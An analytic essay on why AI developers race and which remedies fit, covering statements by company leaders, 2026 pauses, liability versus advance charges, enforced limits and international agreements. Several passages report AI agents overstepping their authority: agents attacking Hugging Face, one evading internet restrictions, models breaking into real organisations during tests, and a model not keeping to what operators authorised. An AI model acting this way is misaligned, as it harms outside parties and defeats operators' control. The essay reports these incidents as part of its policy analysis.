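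Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues in his second essay on pacing that developers' choices determine the size of the risk. If he is over-confident, his mistake may be expecting too much from careful work, which a single overall risk estimate would not reveal. Hubinger gives some reason to suspect that mistake. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making it do what its makers intend) and is not clearly on track to find one. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe in good practice plus moderate caution, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it does not show that the belief is false.

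Musk's explanation from June 2025 contains traces of all the causes. He said he would rather take part than watch because AI was coming anyway, which is a belief about his rivals. He also expected a good outcome, which may be a wrong belief. He added that even if the outcome were bad, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This remark suggests an unusual taste for risk, though it may have been a joke that people have taken too seriously.

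Anthropic gives a more sober version of Musk's first reason. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused companies should be among those at the front. Amodei says this lets Anthropic start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract the same recruits and customers. Mowshowitz replies that a leader who races to set an example also makes others race. Amodei concedes that setting an example works to some extent even from behind, so Anthropic does not strictly need the lead for that. The benefit of being first must come from something else, such as revenue or influence over governments.

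Other leaders, such as Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, see less danger. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks "fictitious", and said it would be delighted if they were right but would operate as if the risks were existential. It also said that the benefits were too great for society to stop developing AI forever. OpenAI therefore can't easily blame its later haste on never having considered the danger.

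Private and public estimates of risk do not seem to differ much, at least at Anthropic, which counts a little against external cost as the explanation. Hubinger published his estimate under his own name, and it falls near the bottom of the range given by his chief executive, Amodei. In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest unreleased models could be released safely, according to Інше ТВ's summary, *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026). Some wanted to stop training new models altogether. Amodei confirmed part of this report within days. However, employees who speak up may be more worried than those who don't, and Anthropic benefits from a reputation for candour that a more secretive rival might not want.

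### Do AI companies want everyone to slow down?

Matthew Barnett doubts that competition makes AI developers go much faster than society would like. He argued that if they wanted collective restraint but felt unable to hold back alone, they would lobby for slower progress internationally while going as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying and took this as a sign that they did not want to go significantly slower.

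In the two-developer game, each developer would vote for a rule that binds both and would race until it had one. People often call AI companies hypocrites for racing while asking to be slowed down, but a trapped developer would do both. An insincere developer could also behave this way, so the behavior doesn't show which kind a company is.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) had already suggested that developers might collectively agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a certain rate per year, and that an international authority might inspect the largest projects. But the blog post raised the limit only as one possibility among several, which falls far short of lobbying for it.

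The case became much stronger in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies used a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, said that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If each developer will be careful only when it expects its rival to be careful too, that knowledge can be enough to change what both do.

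Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but it asked only for the option to slow down, so someone who wanted to continue at full speed for now could sincerely sign it.

Amodei went further in September and called for an immediate slowdown. The four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. That month, Altman told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems without a strong case that the systems would remain under human control, The Tribune reported in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

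*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports further statements from 30 November. Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. He also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact.

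Barnett's observation that companies do not ask for slower progress is therefore out of date. Companies may also have stayed silent earlier for a different reason than the one he gave. In his September essay, Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well, and he compares studying the alignment of that period's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this account, he came to think that research could lower the risk faster, and his estimate of the risk itself need not have changed. In Bostrom's formula for the best delay, expecting faster safety progress can turn "launch now" into "wait".

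Barnett may still be partly right about how much slower developers want to go. Amodei rejects a pause and promises that progress "will still seem fast". An extra year or two is much less than the 51-month gap between the racing and coordinated paces in Gan's main scenario. Either Amodei thinks the danger is much smaller than the 75% Gan assumes, or he is asking only for what he thinks he can get.

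The biggest gap in the evidence between developers' statements and their conduct concerns lobbying. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores accused technology companies of telling the public one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. A company that wanted credit for caution without the obligations would lobby this way, but so would one that preferred a single national rule to many state ones.

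Not every company wants a common limit. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He may think the danger is small enough for each company to manage alone. Meta is also behind the leaders, and a limit would make it harder to catch up. However, Musk's company is behind too, and he backed Amodei's call, so being behind does not by itself determine whether a developer supports a limit.

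### Pauses without a common rule

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 although no rule required it. The first pauses followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It announced this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

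In September OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools such as web access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the decision to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also dropped its plan to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably keep to what its operators had authorised.

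In the two-developer game, slowing down alone leaves a developer worse off. A developer that slows down anyway must think its own next step is more dangerous than the game assumes, or care about more than its own survival and the prize. OpenAI's leaders say in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

But these pauses do little to show why the companies had been moving so fast. The agents' behaviour surprised almost everyone, and surprising bad news would slow a developer with any of the three problems. The reactions of companies that had suffered no comparable accident are more informative, because those companies had the same public evidence without the same embarrassment. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Google released four frontier models between mid-October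 and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals. Google may have had better controls or seen a chance to gain on its competitors.

Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity explains much of OpenAI's conduct equally well. The July attack had an identifiable victim who could sue, whereas most of the harm in an extinction would fall on people who could not. By the end of September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, since its next victims would be business customers. A company that worried only about lawsuits, publicity and sales would stop whatever could soon hurt outsiders, such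 as public releases and agents with internet access. It would have less reason to stop unpublicized research that makes later systems more dangerous.

Anthropic's decision in November is harder to explain this way. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress on security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work. Pretraining a model in November would have exposed Anthropic to little liability that month, so the delay looks like a response to a later danger.

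Commercial motives may still have contributed. Part of the work was to stop thieves from copying the model, which protects Anthropic's most valuable property as well as the public. Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

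The pauses overlapped enough that M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) he also noted that no formal agreement existed. Altman and Brockman later complained of making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. If so, the apparent truce was mostly a coincidence, and each company was guessing what the others would do.

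### A weaker pledge and a faster pace

Anthropic's safety policy had promised to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed that promise, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The new condition closely fits the logic of a race, in which caution is less of a disadvantage for a developer that is well ahead. A company that thought its systems were safe would have had little need for such a condition. But a company may also make a generous promise while it is easy to keep and drop it just before it becomes hard to keep, whatever it believes about rivals. Anthropic's delay in November makes this second explanation less convincing, since its policy probably did not require the delay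 and, by Amodei's own account, its lead was small.

Anthropic's pace is awkward for Amodei's message. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview staff as it prepared to sell shares to the public, e15's *Šéf Anthropicu volal po zbrzdění vývoje AI* reports. METR was still at work when Amodei made his call in September, so most of the acceleration it measured must have come earlier. The finding shows how fast Anthropic was going when he asked everyone to slow down, but it is little evidence of whether the company then did.

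The later delay makes little difference. Even if all progress had stopped for six weeks, a year at double speed would still produce roughly 1.8 times the previous year's progress.

The White House accord of 29 September is even weaker evidence of what developers want. They voluntarily promised to police themselves through measures such as outside audits. Signing required little of them, so a developer with any of the three problems could have done it. The accord also cannot show that the companies would have refused a binding limit, because the administration did not offer them one.

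Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping with research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a legal waiting period four to six times as long. We would expect this gap if Anthropic holds back less than it would like because it fears its competitors. But the proposal is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would accept because Congress showed no sign of passing such a law, so the company might never have to wait that long. No leading developer appears to have signed a promise that would take effect once its rivals signed too.

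### Are the companies asking for rules out of self-interest?

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a powerful company shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large companies could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that such costs would not work for the many small custom models businesses now use. AI safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy but none to the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

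Others suspect that Amodei's warnings are marketing. Quartz described his January essay as partly a "positioning statement" for his company. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists a ploy ahead of the share sale among the possible readings of the September essay. A warning that a product is powerful enough to endanger civilisation may well attract investors. But Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and Amodei's stricter proposals came eleven days later. His demand that the government be able to block releases also seems unlikely to reassure new shareholders, although a company that has just raised that much money can more easily take a principled position.

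The content of the proposals is a better guide to motive than their timing. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted protection would ask for nearly the opposite, a weak national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. The waiting period would probably hurt Anthropic more than most companies, because its AI already writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its own systems.

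Two other parts of Amodei's position suit Anthropic better. He wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, the negligence rule that Weil considers too weak for frontier AI. He also supports stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that such controls defend their advantage in computing power. The controls would also slow Anthropic's foreign rivals without slowing Anthropic. Someone who sincerely fears an authoritarian victory would want them too, so here a difference in values and a commercial interest lead to the same policy.

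OpenAI's proposals are vaguer and harder to judge. Altman and Brockman suggest setting thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and requiring developers to prove their safeguards before they pass each one, but they give no numbers. They did promise to publish OpenAI's own perplexity results over time, although competitors could learn from them. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that limits were "not a natural position" for him because he loves technological acceleration, but that he loves people more. The sacrifices OpenAI accepts will be better evidence of these values than his words.

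A company can be both self-interested and sincere when it calls for limits on AI development. A limit on every developer would make everyone safer even if the company wants it for its own benefit. The company does harm if it uses the risk as an excuse for rules that mainly exclude newcomers, and critics can check for this by reading the proposed rules clause by clause.

### What have governments said?

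The American government has refused to slow down. Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". On the day the companies signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

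Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reason for not pausing, that China would not pause, should no longer apply if China agreed to the same limit. Trump's remarks contain no such condition. They suggest that he wants the benefits of winning the race or thinks the danger is small, although a president may also publicly reject a limit that he would accept in a negotiation in exchange for something else.

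Bessent's argument also assumes that China would take the lead if America slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies delayed each release by six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from the new models, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates come from a single analysis, and delaying releases would not slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the companies. But if the estimates are roughly right, it is a mistake to believe that any American slowdown would give China the lead, and better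 evidence about Chinese progress could help change American policy.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's call were hostile. The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". Amodei's support for export controls made that interpretation easy. Even a government that takes the danger seriously can reject a plan that combines shared safety with its own containment, so the reaction is weak evidence of how likely Chinese leaders think a catastrophe is.

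The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk. In late September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each side learn about accidents in the other's laboratories, but it doesn't limit either side. Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other a limit on speed that would bind both. Such an offer would test Bessent's claim that China will not pause.

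## What happens when the remedy does not fit the cause?

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can leave a developer as reckless as before. The table uses the earlier example of a developer without rivals that runs a 16% risk of catastrophe when the best level is 1%. It shows how far each remedy would cut that risk if a single cause explained the whole excess, and how far it would do so in the original mixed case, where wrong beliefs double the risk, ignoring costs to others quadruples it, and extra risk tolerance doubles it.

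| Remedy | Wrong belief only | External cost only | High risk tolerance only | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Perfect evidence | 1% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Full liability | 16% | 1% | 16% | 4% |
| Evidence and liability | 1% | 1% | 16% | 2% |
| Charge in advance for the expected loss | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Enforced limit of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Full liability here means that the developer expects to pay for the whole loss, although no company could do so after a real catastrophe.

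Even perfect evidence about the risk won't change the behaviour of a developer that already knew how likely a disaster was. Liability has no effect if the developer already counts the whole loss, including harm to others, but thinks it will almost certainly never happen. A charge or a limit works whatever the cause of the recklessness, because it replaces the developer's judgement with a regulator's.

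### Payment afterwards or in advance

Liability's effect on a developer depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to be liable. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the risk is 16%, the developer should expect to pay $160 billion on average, but if it believes the risk is 1%, it expects to pay $10 billion.

If the regulator charges in advance, it estimates the risk and bills the developer $160 billion now, or $10 billion if the developer cuts the risk to 1%. Because the bill is due now, it doesn't look smaller to an optimistic or bold developer. The risk ends up slightly below 1% because the developer still counts a little of the loss as its own.

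Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, points out that charges have a matching weakness, because whoever sets one must estimate the harm before it happens, whereas a court can measure it afterward.

Shavell also models companies that misjudge how much harm they could do, with a regulator who knows better. In his example, each company has $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, and expects a hidden part of the harm to be $10,000. If the companies are right, the regulator should require at least $70 of spending on care and let liability lead most companies to spend more. If the hidden harm is $20,000, the required minimum rises to $81, and if it is zero, the regulator should require nothing. A standard alone does worse than liability alone here, because one standard has to fit companies that pose very different risks.

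The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that the timing of payment matters. Reactor operators had to contribute to the costs of each other's worst accidents, but only after an accident happened. Trout recounts that they set up no effective body to police one another until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which they began paying premiums upfront to an insurer they owned together. That insurer requires its customers to join an industry institute that inspects their plants, and the inspections affect their premiums. The accident itself probably frightened the operators into much of this, so the earlier payments can't explain all of it. Trout also estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion, so most of the advance charge for a $1 trillion disaster would have to go to a government.

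### What if the regulator is wrong?

How well an enforced limit works depends on how accurately the regulator estimates the risk. If the regulator thinks a system is half as dangerous as it really is, a 1% limit allows a 2% risk. With the $1 trillion disaster, that mistake costs society about $3 billion, net of the extra benefits of going faster. If the regulator thinks the system is twice as dangerous as it really is, the developer stops at 0.5% and society loses about $2 billion in benefits. Having no limit costs society about $120 billion.

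Errors could easily be larger than that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose combined estimates agreed with those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. A limit ten times too loose would cost about $67 billion and one ten times too strict about $14 billion, and either would still be better than no limit on this developer. But if the developer had been taking only a 2% risk, the overly strict limit would do more harm than no limit.

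The regulator also has to measure the risk itself. A developer that believes the risk is a sixteenth of its true level would sincerely certify that it met a 1% limit while running a 16% risk. In the mixed case, it would certify 1% while running 2%. A developer whose harm would fall mostly on others might know the true figure and lie.

### Correcting mistakes and external costs together

Fixing one problem can make matters worse if that problem was offsetting another. In Shavell's model, a company that overestimates the danger takes more care, which offsets its weak incentives from liability. Suppose a developer counts only a quarter of the loss but believes the risk is twice what it really is. It runs an actual risk of 2%, which would rise to 4% if it had accurate evidence. So if the sceptics about AI risk are right, better evidence alone would lead the most worried developers to speed up.

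Economists have studied a similar combination of faults among car buyers. *Externalities, Internalities, and the Targeting of Energy Policy* (Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky, 2012) assumes that some buyers give too little weight to fuel costs, so they choose less fuel-efficient cars than they would if they counted those costs fully. The loss they impose on themselves by mistake is called an *internality*. Their cars also emit carbon dioxide, which harms everyone else.

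A fuel tax equal to the harm from emissions deals with the external cost. The government could raise the tax further until inattentive buyers chose the right cars, but fuel would then be too expensive and everyone would drive too little. It is better to combine a fuel tax for the emissions with a subsidy on efficient cars for the buyers' inattention. In a simulation of the American market, the best subsidy raised the price of a car that does 20 miles per gallon by about $800 relative to one that does 25. The fuel tax also left car buyers themselves better off, by $6.90 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it prevented, because it moved them towards cars they would have chosen if they had been paying attention. An over-confident AI developer might likewise benefit from a charge it had opposed, since a catastrophe would destroy it too.

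The case for a subsidy depends on whether the people who change their behaviour are the ones making the mistake. Buyers who ignore fuel costs may also overlook a rebate, while environmentalists who had already counted those costs collect it. Allcott and colleagues gave shoppers randomly chosen rebates on efficient lightbulbs, and separately told some shoppers about the energy savings to measure how much people undervalued them. They found that the best rebate size depended heavily on which type of shopper responded.

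The same problem arises if a court tries to correct over-confidence by raising damages. Suppose two developers each count only a quarter of the loss. One knows the true risk and runs a 4% risk, while the other thinks the risk is a quarter of its true level and runs 16%. Full liability would bring the first to 1% and the second to 4%. Quadruple damages would bring the over-confident developer to 1% but push the well-informed one down to 0.25%. Liability combined with accurate evidence would bring both to 1%, as would an enforced limit.

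Voluntary remedies tend to miss the developers that most need them. Trout notes that over-confident and optimistic people buy less insurance than they should. The fastest developer is probably over-confident or optimistic too, by the logic of the unilateralist's curse. Voluntary insurance would therefore mainly cover the developers that need it least, which is one reason Trout wants it to be compulsory.

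### Can a regulator judge a race without knowing who is right?

A regulator that cannot tell whose estimate of the danger is correct may still be able to show that a race is wasteful. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts from a bet between two economists over the filling of a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was natural down, and Bob thought 10%. The loser would pay the winner $100. To find out who had won, they had to cut the pillow open, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35, so both wanted the bet. Yet whoever was right, the $100 would only move from one man to the other, and the pillow would be ruined.

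This leads to a test that doesn't depend on picking the correct belief. One outcome is *belief-neutral inferior* to another if its total expected welfare is not higher under any reasonable belief and is lower under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are normally those of the people involved and every weighted average of them.

An AI race can fail this test. In the two-developer game, suppose each racer adds 10 percentage points of risk and each developer is sure that it would win 90% of the time if both raced. Each then expects 148.2 from a race and 147 from mutual caution, so both would refuse a limit. But only one of them can win the prize, so whoever wins, their combined payoff is 234 if they race and 294 if they are careful. Racing also lowers the total when they disagree about the danger, as long as everyone thinks racing adds some risk, however small.

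When speed has benefits, a race can be worthwhile under one reasonable belief and harmful under another. In another version of the bet, Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, and removing it would be worth $100 to society if he is right. The bet loses $35 on average by Joe's belief and gains $85 by Bob's, so the test cannot rank betting against not betting. The same can happen with an AI race that brings medicines sooner. The company head's example put the benefit of a faster launch at 3% of the value of every life, so a race would be worthwhile for people now alive if it added less than a 3% risk of extinction. Suppose reasonable estimates of the added risk run from 0.12% to 20%, the final medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. The race would then be worthwhile by the sceptics' estimate but not by the concerned group's.

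Counting future people at full weight lowers the acceptable risk to 0.02%, and the race then fails the test under both estimates. Applying the test doesn't require deciding which estimate is right, but the result still depends on a value judgment about how much weight to give future people.

Brunnermeier and colleagues advise against intervening when the test gives no ranking. That advice is sensible for two adults betting over a pillow, but an AI race also endangers billions of people who never agreed to the bet. The test also cannot detect a mistake that every developer shares. And it requires the regulator to be sure that some of the beliefs are distorted, when experts may disagree because they started from different assumptions.

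The seat-belt example may suit AI better. In it, drivers agree on the average chance of an accident, but each expects accidents to happen to others, so none wears a seat belt. A government can justify a seat-belt law without identifying which drivers are wrong, since they can't all be safer than average. AI developers don't currently agree on the industry's total risk. If they did, but each blamed its rivals' systems, the same reasoning would support compulsory precautions for all of them.

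### How remedies help or block one another

Lawsuits can produce evidence as well as compensation. Trout recounts that when the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information began to emerge about how the owner had run the plant and how well the manufacturer had checked its work. Other plant owners pressed both companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. Private settlements can therefore hide facts that other developers and regulators need.

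Evidence can also make an agreement possible long before it would end a race by itself. In the two-developer game, a rational developer stops racing on its own only if it thinks each racer adds more than about 20.6 points of risk. Suppose a common rule lowers each developer's payoff by 10, because inspectors slow its work and see its secrets. Signing is then worthwhile for any developer that thinks each racer adds more than about 3.3 points. A developer whose estimate is 10 points gains 20 by signing, but one whose estimate is 1 point loses 7 and refuses. Evidence that raised the second developer's estimate to 4 points would lead it to sign. If evidence doesn't change its estimate, the first developer could pay it 8 to sign and still come out 12 ahead.

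A mismatch between remedy and cause matters most between states, because no regulator can impose a limit on rival governments. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on how bad each state believes a catastrophe would be, and they caution that self-interest may not be enough for a moratorium if states cannot verify each other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on those beliefs changing. It predicts that other countries will join America and China once they understand the risks better, though it acknowledges that the political obstacles are significant today.

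In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that states convinced that frontier AI is dangerous will accept more intrusive terms. His example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries let international inspectors into their nuclear sites. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war. The comparison is imperfect because the treaty requires inspections of countries that gave up nuclear weapons, while an AI agreement would have to bind the countries leading in AI.

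Disagreement about risk can also stop states from signing an agreement to pause AI. Such an agreement could let a council of experts decide when AI has become safe enough to end the pause. Finke expects this to put governments off, since a government may give more weight to unemployment than to rogue AI, or may be more or less cautious than the council. Better evidence would resolve only the factual part of that disagreement. Finke suggests the council could instead judge narrower technical questions, such as whether researchers have solved a fixed list of safety problems.

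Finke's preferred design lets states sign before they have settled the dispute. They would agree to limit the computing power used to train AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. A state could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Finke acknowledges that, with a fixed end date, developers that expect the limit to lapse can spend the pause preparing to race when it does.
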